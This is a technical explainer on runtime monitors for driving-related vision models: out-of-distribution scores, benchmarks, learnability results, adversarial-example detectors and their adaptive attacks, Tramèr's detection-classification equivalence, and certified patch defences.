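Box abstraction is another name for recording activation ranges. Each neuron i in a chosen layer gets an interval from mᵢ to Mᵢ, which covers its values on the training set D plus a small margin δ:

$$m_i = \min_{x\in D} h_i(x) - \delta, \qquad M_i = \max_{x\in D} h_i(x) + \delta .$$

The checker flags an input if even one neuron's value falls outside its interval. The check takes two comparisons per neuron, assumes nothing about how the values are distributed, and always accepts every training image. Cheng and colleagues also note that if engineers can prove that no point inside the box leads to a dangerous output, the proof covers every input the checker accepts. This is much easier than proving the same for all possible images, because the proof involves only the layers after the box.

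The weakness of the box is that it includes regions with few or no training images. In the car and pedestrian example, a thousand training images might span −5 to 5 on the first feature and −1.6 to 1.6 on the second. The point (0, 1.5) lies inside this box, although few if any training images came near it. Its squared Mahalanobis distance is 13, which is high enough to flag it. The box for a layer with hundreds of neurons has vastly more empty corners.

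One fix is to sort the training features into clusters and draw a separate box around each. Another is to record which neurons are on and off for every training image, then flag any input whose pattern differs from every recorded one in more than a few places. Some designs instead loosen the check, tolerating a couple of neurons out of range to reduce false alarms. Box methods also work on object detectors, which find and label several objects in an image. Schotschneider and colleagues report that a 2024 design using several boxes performed strongly on two collections of driving images and added little computation.

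### Reconstruction and density models

In an autoencoder checker, if e is the part that compresses the image and g the part that rebuilds it, the score is the reconstruction error

$$r(x) = \lVert x - g(e(x)) \rVert^2 .$$

The typical failure of a reconstruction-based checker is an unfamiliar image that is easy to reconstruct. A bank of fog contains little detail to get wrong, while a familiar but busy street contains a lot, so the fog may well get the lower reconstruction error. An early design by Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel gave a small detector the reconstruction error along with the classifier's features and softmax output, but that detector needed unfamiliar images to train on.

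A checker can use a density model, often called a generative model, to estimate p(x), the probability density of familiar images, and flag images with low density. However, researchers have repeatedly found that such models assign a higher density to unfamiliar images than to familiar ones.

Geometry is part of the explanation. In a toy model where each of the 3,072 colour values of a 32 by 32 image is an independent standard normal variable, the log density is −½Σxᵢ² plus a constant. The image with the highest density is therefore a uniform grey square, with every value at zero. The model almost never generates anything like it, because Σxᵢ² is nearly always between 2,800 and 3,300 for generated images. But a checker that flags low densities would accept the grey square, since its density is about e¹⁵³⁶ times that of a typical image. Each noisy image has a lower density, but there are so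 many more of them that together they have almost all the probability.

A checker could flag unusually high densities as well as low ones. Li and colleagues object that the several ways to define a typical density lead to very different decisions, and that the choice among them can be arbitrary.

Their main objection follows from Bayes' rule. The odds that an image is unfamiliar are

$$\frac{P(\text{unfamiliar}\mid x)}{P(\text{familiar}\mid x)} = \frac{P(\text{unfamiliar})}{P(\text{familiar})}\cdot\frac{p(x\mid\text{unfamiliar})}{p(x\mid\text{familiar})},$$

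and a density model supplies only the last denominator. Li and colleagues illustrate this with familiar data from a normal distribution with mean 0 and unfamiliar data from one with mean 2, both with standard deviation 1. A perfect model of the familiar data treats −2 and 2 as equally suspicious, and its AUROC works out at 0.86. The best possible score simply increases with x and reaches 0.92. A badly wrong model that puts the familiar data far to the left ranks the points in that better order.

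The researchers found the same pattern in larger models. They fitted a normal distribution to each class of ImageNet features, then deliberately worsened the fit by replacing the covariance matrix with the identity matrix in steps. Detection improved at every step. Among models trained on photographs of celebrities' faces, those that fitted the faces better were not consistently better at flagging CIFAR-10's animals and vehicles. A diffusion model, the type used in many image generators, also failed badly.

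### Learning from the main model's errors

An error predictor is a network trained on examples of the main model being right and wrong. It predicts errors directly instead of detecting unfamiliar inputs, but someone has to collect examples of the main model's errors to train it.

Vardal, Hawkins and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components*, manufactured them. Their main model reads German speed limit signs and was right on 98% of clear images. They took 4,110 of these images and added haze, by mixing each pixel with a fog colour C,

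$$x' = (1-\varepsilon)\,x + \varepsilon\, C,$$

and blur, by averaging neighbouring pixels. Five strengths of each, including none, made 25 combinations and 102,750 images. The main model's accuracy was at least 70% on 15 of the combinations, between 40% and 70% on seven, and below 40% on three. The researchers labelled every image in a combination accordingly, as safe for normal driving, for driving at limited speed, or not at all. They trained a second network on 80% of the images, and it chose the right label for 92% of the rest.

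Always choosing "normal driving" would have scored 60%, so the network had learned something. But the test was easy because training and test images came from the same shuffled pool. The test images had the same 25 combinations of haze and blur as the training images and were almost always other versions of the same photographs. Each label also applies to a combination of haze and blur, not to the main model's result on a single image. If the main model misreads a perfectly clear sign, the correct label is still "normal driving", so a network that only judges haze and blur could score 100% without catching that error.

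Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, used natural errors. Their main model is YOLOv8, a widely used object detector, and the only errors that count are missed people. An image is unsafe if the detector misses at least one person, which means that no sufficiently confident box overlaps the person's true outline box well enough. (The overlapping area must be at least half of the area that the two boxes cover together.)

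The checker uses the detector's internal features and those of DINO, a general-purpose vision network trained on images without labels. A small trained network lets the two sets of features interact and turns them into two vectors, a and b, of 64 numbers each. The score is the cosine of the angle between them:

$$s(x) = \frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert} .$$

Training pushes the cosine up for safe images and down for unsafe ones, and the finished checker accepts an image if its cosine is above 0.843. Two random directions in 64 dimensions are nearly at right angles, with a cosine usually within 0.125 of zero. Zimmermann and colleagues therefore expected the checker to flag an image by default if it was unfamiliar to either network.

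The checker was trained on about 58,000 photographs from COCO, a standard collection, and tested on 2,693 others, with its threshold set for a 5% false-alarm rate. The detector found 64.3% of the people without a checker and 84.5% of the people in the images the checker accepted. Replacing the checker with any of three detectors of unfamiliar inputs, adapted to the same task, gave only 65.1% to 65.5%. The checker told safe from unsafe images with an AUROC of 0.929, compared with 0.543 for the best of those three.

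An image with twenty people is much more likely to contain someone the detector missed than an image with one person, so part of this success may come from recognising crowds, though probably not the main part. A classifier that used only DINO's features, which should reveal a crowd, reached 69.1%. Most of the improvement over that classifier came from the detector's own features. The cosine mattered little, since replacing it with an ordinary small classifier lowered the result by only 0.8 percentage points.

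The checker did much worse on unfamiliar kinds of image. The researchers kept the same threshold and tested it on cartoons, sketches, paintings, handmade objects, tattoos and bad weather. On average, the share of people found rose only from 29.1% to 34.2%. In bad weather it rose from 66.1% to 71.4%, and on tattoos from 9.5% to 11.9%. The checker was therefore accepting tattoo images in which the detector missed nearly everyone, and the expected flag by default often failed to appear. (The paper's conclusion gives 85% for both ordinary and novel images, but its results table contradicts this.)

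Labelled errors are scarce because a good main model makes few. At 100 errors per million frames, collecting 1,000 errors would require labelling ten million frames. The main model's training images are a poor source because training has already removed most of its errors on them. Zimmermann and colleagues had many errors to train a checker on only because their detector, at its chosen confidence setting, missed more than a third of the people. A detector good enough for a car would make far fewer errors for a checker to learn from.

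An error predictor also can't be relied on to flag kinds of error that were absent from its training. In an experiment on a related design, Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards, porcupines and "anything else", with cups and skyscrapers as the examples of anything else. The network then put bottles and cans into that class, but not hamsters or mice, which are closer to the known classes than to cups and skyscrapers.

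A larger supply of unfamiliar images helps up to a point. In outlier exposure, the developer trains the main model to give every class the same probability on such images, by adding a second term to the loss:

$$L = \mathbb{E}_{\text{familiar}}\big[\ell(f(x),y)\big] + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{unfamiliar}}\big[\ell(f(x'),u)\big].$$

Here ℓ is the usual classification loss, u assigns equal probability to every class, and α sets the weight of the second term. In tests by Li and colleagues, training with this loss improved detection of most new classes, though not of handwritten digits. It also cut the main model's accuracy on altered images of familiar objects by over 10%. This makes it a poor choice for a car, which should recognise a pedestrian in the rain as well as report that the rain is unusual.

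The practical approach is to train an error predictor for the errors one can collect and keep a distance score for the rest. On sketches, a feature-distance method called ViM found 34.1% of people, while the error predictor of Zimmermann and colleagues found 29.5%. Combining scores does not always help. When Li and colleagues added a softmax score to a Mahalanobis score, the sum beat both scores on some networks and image sets but not on others.

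### Checks by large pre-trained models

A vision-language model such as CLIP, trained on captioned images from the internet, turns images and texts into vectors that lie close together when the text fits the image. A checker can use it to compare an image with the names of the main model's classes, K, and with a list of other words, N, called negative texts. If v is the image's vector and t_k the vector for word k, one such score is

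$$S(x) = \frac{\sum_{k\in K} e^{\cos(v,t_k)/\tau}}{\sum_{k\in K} e^{\cos(v,t_k)/\tau} + \sum_{n\in N} e^{\cos(v,t_n)/\tau}},$$

where τ is a constant that sharpens the contrast. The checker flags images with a low S. It needs neither the main model nor its training data, only a list of classes and a good choice of negative texts.

The checker's independence from the main model is also a weakness. A pedestrian half hidden by fog may still match the word "pedestrian" well enough for the checker to accept the image, yet the main model may miss the pedestrian. Results from Zimmermann and colleagues are consistent with this. When their detector of unfamiliar inputs used only DINO's features, the main model found 65.2% of the people in accepted images, hardly more than with no checker.

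These models are also large. DINO has 86 million parameters and the CLIP version that Zimmermann and colleagues tried has 427 million, so running one as a second network on every frame adds significant delay. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest checking only every few frames, but waiting for the next check uses up part of the short time in which a flag can still prevent a collision.

### What current benchmarks show

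OpenOOD, the standard benchmark for image classifiers, separates near from far out-of-distribution images. Genç and colleagues explain in *A Systematic Comparison of Training Objectives for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Image Classification* (2026) that near images resemble the familiar classes in meaning or appearance, while far images differ from them more substantially. The usual measure, for which lower is better, is the share of unfamiliar images that a checker accepts when its threshold accepts 95% of familiar ones.

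The figures below come from *RankOOD* (2025), which compares older methods on a 200-class version of ImageNet, and *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026), which presents a method based on CLIP. For the CLIP method, the near and far figures each cover a single set of images.

| Familiar images | Method | Near images accepted | Far images accepted |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| ImageNet, 200 classes | Maximum softmax probability | 54.8% | 35.4% |
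| ImageNet, 200 classes | Mahalanobis distance | 79.1% | 61.7% |
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | CLIP with negative texts | 60.9% | 18.2% (textures) |
| CIFAR-100 | CLIP with negative texts | 60.1% (CIFAR-10) | 0.01% (digits) |
| CIFAR-10 | CLIP with negative texts | 37.3% (CIFAR-100) | 0.00% (digits) |

Telling photographs from handwritten digits is a solved problem. Near images, which are unfamiliar but resemble the training data, are harder to detect. A method that its developers report as the best on AUROC still accepts between a third and three fifths of them. Some distance methods do worse on near images than guessing, which has an AUROC of 0.5. In *BootOOD* (2025), for example, an ensemble of Mahalanobis scores on CIFAR-100 has an AUROC of 0.467 on near images and 0.665 on far ones.

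The best method for far images may not be the best for near ones. *Synthesizing Near-Boundary OOD Samples for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) introduces a method that used 50,000 ImageNet images and beat all its competitors on far images, but methods built on classifiers trained with the full 1.2 million images typically did better on near ones. The boundary between near and far also varies between sources. *RankOOD* counts iNaturalist, a collection of photographs of plants and animals, as far from ImageNet, while the textbook *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) lists it as near.

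Older results are of little use for choosing a method now. In *A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Noda, Miyai and colleagues (2025) report that scores on the conventional benchmarks no longer separate good methods from better ones. They built three harder benchmarks, one of them from real-world data. Recent CLIP-based methods struggled on all three to varying degrees, and none was consistently ahead. There are still many methods to choose from. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) compares its box method with 22 others. A developer will learn more from running their own near test, such as leaving one class of traffic sign out of training and measuring how often the checker flags it. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* recommends getting unfamiliar images this way.

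Checkers for object detection are in a poorer state than those for classification. *FindMeIfYouCan* (2025) reports that evaluation had relied on a single benchmark, which does not penalise a detector for ignoring an unknown object, though this may be the most dangerous outcome for a car. The paper adds new test sets at three distances from the training data (near, far and farther) and adopts measures from research on finding unknown objects. Methods that score well in classification also do poorly when adapted to detection. The three adapted methods in the test by Zimmermann and colleagues had AUROCs between 0.525 and 0.543 on ordinary photographs, close to guessing, and between 0.524 and 0.689 on the unfamiliar kinds.

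### When detection is learnable

Near images are hard partly for mathematical reasons. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, which won an outstanding paper award at the machine learning conference NeurIPS, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) studied what any method can achieve if it trains only on familiar data. They call detection learnable if some training method gets arbitrarily close to the best achievable error as the number of familiar examples grows. The same method must do so for every combination of familiar and unfamiliar data within a stated range.

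Let R_in(h) be the error of a decision rule h on familiar inputs, R_out(h) its error on unfamiliar ones, and α the share of inputs that are unfamiliar. Detection is learnable only if, for every α,

$$\inf_h\big[(1-\alpha)R_{\text{in}}(h)+\alpha R_{\text{out}}(h)\big] = (1-\alpha)\inf_h R_{\text{in}}(h)+\alpha\inf_h R_{\text{out}}(h).$$

In words, one rule must be able to do as well as possible on both familiar and unfamiliar inputs at the same time. Suppose a blurred shape could be either a familiar or an unfamiliar sign. The checker should accept it if unfamiliar signs are rare and flag it if they are common. The training images are the same in both cases, so no method can learn from them which rule to use.

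The extended version, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024), proves that detection is not learnable if there are no restrictions on the familiar and unfamiliar data. It can be unlearnable even when the two never overlap, because a finite training set leaves gaps and there is no way to tell from the data which gaps later familiar images will fill. The proof for non-overlapping data applies to families of rules that have limited complexity and include at least one rule that accepts infinitely many inputs. Fixed-size neural networks generally meet the complexity condition.

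Detection is learnable when familiar and unfamiliar inputs never overlap, the number of possible inputs is finite, and the rules are flexible enough to divide those inputs in almost any way. The number of possible digital images is technically finite, but there are about 10⁷³⁹⁸ possible colour images of just 32 by 32 pixels. Fang and colleagues also conclude that detection is learnable when unfamiliar images differ clearly from familiar ones in both meaning and style, as far images do. They advise against expecting any single method to work everywhere.

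The best reply is Garov and Chaudhuri's *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025). It relaxes the definition of learnability so that a method need only stop after some finite number of examples, even if no one can state a limit in advance. It is still not enough that familiar and unfamiliar inputs never overlap. But detection becomes learnable if a gap wider than some known distance τ separates them, or if they don't overlap and either kind has a smoothly varying density. If the familiar inputs also lie within a region of known size, a single limit on the number of examples holds for all of them.

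For the gap, their general procedure amounts to accepting an input only if it lies within τ of some training example. This is a nearest-neighbour checker, so the theorem justifies such checkers. It also shows how many training examples they need in the worst case, which is enough to cover the whole familiar region with balls of radius τ. If that region is a 64-dimensional ball of radius 10τ, this takes at least 10⁶⁴ balls. Real images probably fill only a thin part of the space, which may be why far smaller training sets work. Garov and Chaudhuri likewise suggest that practical methods may succeed because real data and benchmarks have convenient properties.

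A developer therefore has to ask whether the particular application has a gap. There is surely one between traffic signs and a cow, but there may be none between a 60 sign and a foreign sign that differs from it by one thin stroke.

### Do the scores measure the right thing?

Li and colleagues make a different objection, which applies even where the gap is wide. A network trained only on cars and trucks never had to learn what distinguishes a dog, so its features may not contain the difference, even though a dog is easy to tell from a truck. Its output reflects only the choice between car and truck. They think no adjustment of the score can fix this. To measure how much a larger network helps, they trained a simple classifier on labelled features of both familiar and unfamiliar images, an advantage no real checker has. Even with features from a very large version of DINO, the classifier's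 AUROC was more than five percentage points below perfect on a hard set of new classes.

The objection is strong when these scores are used to detect unfamiliar images, but weaker when they are used in a checker, which is meant to catch the main model's errors. A photograph with several objects is familiar, so flagging it counts as a mistake in an OOD test, but the flag is useful in a checker if the main model often gets such photographs wrong. This answers only half of the objection, because an unfamiliar object that the main model confidently misclassifies counts as a miss in both uses.

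A different checker might also reduce the five-point shortfall. That figure is for a linear classifier that reads the network's last layer of features, but a checker can read other layers or another network. Schotschneider and colleagues describe a checker for laser-based object detectors that was better at finding objects the detector had missed when it used earlier layers.

Li and colleagues want methods that estimate the probability that an input comes from a different distribution. Such an estimate requires some idea of what that distribution looks like, and they concede that in autonomous driving the unfamiliar inputs are different every time. Until somebody solves this problem, developers will keep using imperfect scores. They have reason to prefer features from a network pre-trained on many classes, because Li and colleagues found that these generally improve detection.

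### The families compared

| Family | Data needed | Access to the main model | Running cost | Characteristic miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output scores | Familiar images to set the threshold | Logits or probabilities | Almost none | An unfamiliar object that the model classifies confidently |
| Feature distances | Training images, with class labels for Mahalanobis | One hidden layer | Small for Mahalanobis; a search through stored features for nearest neighbours | An unfamiliar object with a familiar object's features, such as a dog among cats |
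| Box abstraction | Training images | One or more hidden layers | Two comparisons per neuron | A new combination of values that are each within range |
| Autoencoders | Familiar images without labels | None | One extra network | An unfamiliar image that is easy to rebuild |
| Density models | Familiar images without labels | None | One extra network, often a large one | A plain image with a high density |
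| Error predictors | Labelled errors, natural or manufactured | Results for making the labels; hidden layers in some designs | One extra network | A kind of error absent from training |
| Large pre-trained models | Class names and negative texts, or familiar images | None, unless combined with the model's features | One very large extra network | A recognisable scene that the main model misreads |

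## Find out whether the checker can stop deliberate attacks

A checker that does well on fog or foreign signs may still miss a sticker designed to get past it. Developers have built checkers, called detectors, specifically for adversarial inputs. Each kind of detector assumes something about what attacks look like, and an adaptive attacker will try to violate that assumption.

### Four ways to look for an attack

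The most direct way to detect attacks is to alter training images with known attacks and train a second network to tell the altered images from the originals. Some designs give this network the image itself, and others give it the activations of the main model's hidden layers. Either way, the network learns the traces of the attacks its developers chose, so it works only if later attacks leave similar traces.

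Statistical tests measure how far an input's pixels or features are from those of ordinary images, much as a feature-distance checker does. They assume that altering an image to deceive a network also makes it unusual by this measure. Some tests need a whole batch of images at once, so they are of little use in a car that must judge each frame as it arrives.

A checker can also run the main model on both the original image and a slightly blurred or otherwise transformed copy, and flag the image if the two outputs differ too much. One such method in the survey by Schotschneider and colleagues compares the two sets of softmax probabilities, p and q, using their Kullback-Leibler divergence, Σ pₖ log(pₖ/qₖ), which is zero when they are identical. This approach relies on attacks being so fragile that a small disturbance restores the correct label. Many attacks are, because the usual algorithms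 stop altering the image soon after the label changes. But an attacker who expects the blurring can look for an alteration that still fools the model after blurring.

Other methods look for patches, small areas such as a printed sticker where the attacker can change the pixels freely. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compares eleven patch defences on images of people. Some look for abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels, unusually disordered texture or abnormally strong activations. Others train a network to outline patches or use a generative model to find areas unlike ordinary images. Most then erase the suspicious area and run the object detector again, but a checker could flag the image instead.

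These methods assume that a patch looks different from its surroundings. Attackers can make patches that resemble a dog or a cartoon, and one defence, SAC, gave no benefit against them. The benchmark's score is average precision, which reaches 100 when an object detector finds every person without drawing false boxes. SAC raised the score from 37 to 49 against an ordinary patch, but left it at 73 against one kind of natural-looking patch. The disguise also made the attack much weaker, even without SAC.

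The choice of training patches can make a large difference. Against a pattern called AdvCloak, the object detector scored only 4 with SAC defending it. After Zheng and colleagues retrained SAC on a larger and more varied collection of patches, which did not include AdvCloak, the score rose to 71. But the same retraining raised another defence's score only from 18 to 22.

The method that outlined patches most accurately was not the best at restoring the detection of people. A developer should therefore measure how many of the main model's errors the checker catches rather than how many patches it finds, since some patches do no harm.

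### Ten detectors and an attacker who knows about them

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, re-evaluated ten detectors from seven papers. The detectors included second networks, statistical tests, and methods based on blurring or randomisation. They considered three attackers: one who was unaware of the detector, one who knew its design but not its trained weights, and one who knew everything about it.

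All ten detectors failed against the fully informed attacker. On CIFAR-10, the altered images that evaded them looked unchanged to a person. Six were also much weaker than their developers had believed against an attacker who didn't know about them but used a stronger attack than the original papers had tried. One detector caught 99% of simple attacks, but the best version Carlini and Wagner could train caught 81% of the stronger attacks and wrongly flagged 28% of ordinary images.

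Some apparent differences between attacked and ordinary images came from the test data. One detector worked well on handwritten digits because every digit image has a blank border, which the attacks had disturbed. CIFAR-10 photographs have no blank border, and the difference disappeared there. Another detector scored how typical an image's features were. For four out of five CIFAR-10 photographs, the attacked version scored as more typical than the original.

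The most resistant detector switched off random parts of the network and checked whether the network's answers stayed the same. It still caught 60% of the altered images in the researchers' first informed attack. They worked out why the attack had failed, redesigned it and then succeeded 98% of the time. If they had stopped after the first attempt, they could have reported the detector as fairly robust.

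An adaptive attacker can do everything an unaware attacker can, and more, so the detection rate against an unaware attacker is only an upper limit on the rate against an adaptive one. In these ten cases, the rate against adaptive attackers was far below that limit.

The networks of 2017 were small, but Zheng and colleagues found in 2025 that adaptive attacks could still bypass many patch defences. SAC was among the easiest to bypass. PAD held up well, which they attribute partly to its large, complex segmentation network making attacks hard to optimise. That difficulty is a weak reason for confidence, since the randomised detector of 2017 also seemed hard to attack until somebody found a better approach. PAD also takes about 30 seconds per image. There is a better argument for two other defences, which look for strong activations or disordered texture. Patches seem to need these traits to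 work, so an attacker who suppresses them also weakens the patch.

### Tramèr's theorem

Tramèr (2022) proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that detecting attacked images and classifying them correctly are equivalent tasks given unlimited computing time, except that detection can cope with changes twice as large. Researchers had turned to detection because it seemed easier.

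Let d(x, x̂) be a distance between two images, such as the largest change in any colour value, and let ε be the largest distance the attacker may use. A classifier f always returns a label. The main model and checker together form a function g, which returns the main model's label if the checker accepts the image and the symbol ⊥ if it flags it. For images x with correct labels y, the two robust risks are

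$$R^{\varepsilon}_{\text{adv}}(f)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{d(x,\hat x)\le\varepsilon}\mathbf 1\{f(\hat x)\ne y\}\Big],$$

$$R^{\varepsilon}_{\text{adv-det}}(g)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{d(x,\hat x)\le\varepsilon}\mathbf 1\{g(x)\ne y\ \text{or}\ g(\hat x)\notin\{y,\bot\}\}\Big].$$

The classifier's risk is the share of images it misclassifies under at least one permitted change. The risk with detection is the share of images for which the system flags or misclassifies the unaltered version, or mislabels at least one altered version without flagging it. Counting flags on unaltered images prevents a checker that flags everything from getting a perfect score.

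According to the theorem, if g has a robust risk with detection of β at distance ε, some classifier f has a robust risk of at most β at distance ε/2. On unaltered images, f makes no more errors than g, if g's false alarms count as errors.

Given a possibly altered image x̂, the classifier f runs g. If g returns a label, f returns the same label. If g flags x̂, f searches all the images within ε/2 of x̂ for one that g accepts, and returns the label g gives it. If there is none, f guesses.

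To see why this works, take an image x on which g is robust, and let the attacker change it by at most ε/2 to get x̂. If g accepts x̂, the label must be y, because x̂ is well within ε of x. If g flags x̂, the search is certain to find something, because x itself lies within ε/2 of x̂ and g accepts x. The search may come across a different accepted image x′ first, but by the triangle inequality

$$d(x,x')\le d(x,\hat x)+d(\hat x,x')\le \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}=\varepsilon .$$

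Since g never gives a wrong label to an image within ε of x, the label of x′ is also y. So f is robust at ε/2 wherever g is robust at ε. Similarly, in coding theory, a code that can detect a certain number of errors in a message can correct half as many.

Conversely, a classifier f with robust risk β at ε/2 can be turned into a classifier g whose robust risk with detection at ε is at most β. The new classifier g flags an input x̂ if f labels some image within ε/2 of x̂ differently from x̂, and otherwise returns f(x̂).

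Take an image x on which f is robust at ε/2. Every image within ε/2 of x gets the label y, so g accepts x and labels it correctly. Now suppose that g also accepts some x̂ within ε of x. The image halfway between x and x̂ lies within ε/2 of both. It gets the label y because it is close to x, and the same label as x̂ because g accepted x̂. The label of x̂ is therefore y. (This needs a distance for which a halfway image always exists, as it does for the usual distances if one ignores the rounding of pixel values.)

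With this construction, g raises a false alarm whenever f classifies an ordinary image correctly but a small change to the image would alter the label.

### Checking a claim against the theorem

Tramèr imagines a detector for CIFAR-10 with a claimed robust accuracy of 90% at ε = 8/255, which means the attacker can shift each colour value, on a scale of 0 to 255, by up to 8. The claim is that for 90% of images, the system classifies the original correctly and either flags or correctly classifies every permitted alteration. If that is true, the theorem implies that there is a classifier that gets 90% of images right under every change of up to 4/255.

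When Tramèr wrote, the best classifier trained without extra data was from 2021 and had a robust accuracy of about 79% at 4/255. The detector would therefore imply a classifier that fails less than half as often. Most researchers would examine such a claim about a classifier very carefully, and they should examine the claim about the detector just as carefully. Anyone judging a new detector should compare it with the best robust accuracy classifiers have reached by then, since the same 90% would be less surprising if they had reached 88%.

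Tramèr applied this check to 14 published detectors. Most papers did not report the robust risk, so he computed a lower limit on the claimed robust accuracy by subtracting the ordinary error rate, the rate of undetected attacks and the false-alarm rate from 100%. For one CIFAR-10 detector, these rates were 5%, 19% and 20%, which leaves 56%. At half the distance, the best classifier reached 10% robust accuracy. Another detector's results implied 75% where the best classifier reached 30%.

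The results for 12 of the 14 detectors implied that classifiers far better than any then known were possible, although none of the papers had claimed such a breakthrough. Other researchers had already broken several of these detectors. In one set of results on handwritten digits, the attacker could make changes larger than the average distance from a digit to the nearest image of a different digit. Changes that large can often turn one digit into a normal image of another, which leaves nothing to detect.

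Most of these papers tested only fixed attacks, and Tramèr treated their figures as estimates of worst-case performance. A developer who claims only to catch those particular attacks is not implying a breakthrough, but also has no evidence of how the checker would perform against an attacker who adapts to it. Passing the check does not prove robustness, because a detector with a modest claim can still be broken.

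### What the theorem leaves open

The classifier in the proof needs no more training data than the detector, but too much computing time to be practical. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, and shifting each by a whole number between −4 and 4 gives up to 9³⁰⁷², or about 10²⁹³¹, images to search. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out a good, fast detector for which no practical classifier exists.

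Tramèr thinks such a detector would still be surprising, because robust classifiers seem to be limited more by data than by computing power. Training on attacked images can already produce a network that withstands attacks on all its CIFAR-10 training images, but it does much worse on new ones. A longer search at run time probably wouldn't fix that, though nobody has proved this.

Results for certified defences, which come with a mathematical proof, fit his view. A certified classifier for CIFAR-10 had a robust accuracy of 39% at a distance of 4/255, and a certified detector had 37% at 8/255. When the distances were doubled, the classifier had 33% at 8/255 and the detector had 32% at 16/255.

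The theorem also concerns one main model and checker under one fixed distance. It does not show whether adding a checker to a given car is worthwhile. If the main model alone fails on every attacked image and the checker catches 40% of these errors, that improvement may be real without contradicting the theorem. Because the theorem counts a false alarm as a failure, it hardly restricts a checker that is allowed to flag half of all ordinary images.

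The proof does not apply to patches. The natural measure of a patch is the size of the smallest square that contains all the changed pixels. This is not a distance in the mathematical sense, because it violates the triangle inequality, which the proof needs. For example, two small stickers in opposite corners of an image each fit in a small square, but together they fit only in a square that covers nearly the whole image.

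### Guarantees against patches

Certified patch detection relies on masks. Suppose the attacker can place one square patch of a known maximum size anywhere in the image. The developer chooses a set of slightly larger square masks so that at least one completely covers the patch, wherever it is. The system classifies the image once without a mask and once with each mask in place, and flags the image if any labels differ.

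A clean image has a certificate if all its masked copies get the correct label y. Suppose an attacker adds a patch to this image. One of the masks hides the patch completely, so applying it gives the same result as masking the clean image, and that copy gets the label y. If the patch has changed the label of the unmasked image, the two labels disagree and the system flags the image. Otherwise, the label is still y and the patch has done no harm. The argument doesn't depend on what is printed on the patch or what the attacker knows. *PatchDEMUX* (2025) explains that later adaptive attacks can't undermine such a guarantee if the patch stays within the stated limits.

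*Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2025) reports that this basic scheme certifies 69.3% of ImageNet images and 74.3% of images of German traffic signs against a patch covering 2% of the image. The scheme fails to certify an image if any mask changes the label, for instance by hiding the digits of a speed limit.

Their own method, HiCert, also flags an image if the network's confidence on any masked copy is below a threshold. It can therefore certify a clean image even if the network mislabels some masked copies, as long as its confidence on those copies is low. If the network correctly labels the copy in which the mask covers the patch, that label exposes the patch as before. If it mislabels that copy, its low confidence triggers the flag. With a threshold of 0.8, HiCert certifies 82.0% of the ImageNet images and 91.7%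 of the traffic signs.

HiCert gains these certificates by raising more false alarms. On ImageNet, it flags 48.6% of the clean images that the network classifies correctly, compared with 16.0% for the basic scheme. It both certifies and accepts 42.4% of clean images, compared with 69.3% for the basic scheme. The basic scheme is therefore better by Tramèr's definition, which counts a false alarm as a failure. Raising HiCert's threshold to 0.9 increases the certified share to 82.4%, but also increases the false alarms to 83.4%.

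Other certified defences guarantee the correct label even when a patch is present, so the system doesn't need a fallback. The best known, PatchCleanser, covers parts of the image with pairs of masks. If the network labels the clean image correctly under every pair, no permitted patch can change the system's answer. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (Saxena, Verma and colleagues, 2026) found that PatchCleanser certified only 4.8% of traffic signs with a normally trained network, because a mask over the centre can hide the symbol. Training the network on signs covered by the same masks raised the certified share to 60.0%.

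| Method | Images | Guarantee | Certified share | Cost on clean images |
|---|---|---|---:|---|
| Basic masking | ImageNet | Correct label or flag | 69.3% | 16.0% of correct results flagged |
| HiCert, threshold 0.8 | ImageNet | Correct label or flag | 82.0% | 48.6% of correct results flagged |
| PatchCleanser | ImageNet | Correct label | 62.1% | Accuracy of 83.9% |
| PatchCleanser with masked training | Traffic signs | Correct label | 60.0% | Accuracy falls from 99.2% to 93.7% |

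The patches cover 2% of the image on ImageNet and 2.4% on the traffic signs. The PatchCleanser figures for ImageNet come from *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025). The loss of accuracy on traffic signs means that the system misreads 6.3% of ordinary signs instead of 0.8%, nearly eight times as many. Unless attacks are common, the defense could cause more harm than it prevents.

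Certifying the label also takes more computation. With a 6 by 6 grid of masks, Saxena and colleagues' method needs up to 666 predictions per image, or 6,660 a second for a camera that takes 10 frames a second. With the same grid, a checker that only flags suspicious images needs 37 predictions per image. *CertMask* (2025) reduces the computation that certified defences need, but leaves video and patches of unknown size to later work.

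The size limit is a serious restriction. If a stop sign 75 centimetres across fills the image, a patch covering 2.4% of the image is less than 12 centimetres wide. The guarantee would not cover the 20-centimetre sticker in the requirement set earlier, or two smaller stickers.

Whether a clean image has a certificate depends on its correct label, which the system doesn't know on the road. The certified share therefore describes only a test set, and a frame the checker accepts on the road may have no certificate. *MRCert* (2026) works on certifying images that may already contain a patch, so that the system could get a guarantee for the image it receives.

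Certified defences for object detectors are less developed. Against a well-known single-patch attack, Zheng and colleagues measured average precision of about 69 with two certified defences, compared with 87 with the best uncertified defences and 32 with no defence. But the attack did not adapt to the defences, and protection against adaptive attackers is the main reason to want a certificate.

### A second sensor

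A second sensor can make an attack harder, because the attacker may have to deceive both. Tramèr's proof still holds if x is a camera image paired with a laser scan, but it is much less useful in practice, because few researchers have measured the robustness of classifiers that take such pairs. There is therefore no good benchmark for judging a claim about a detector.

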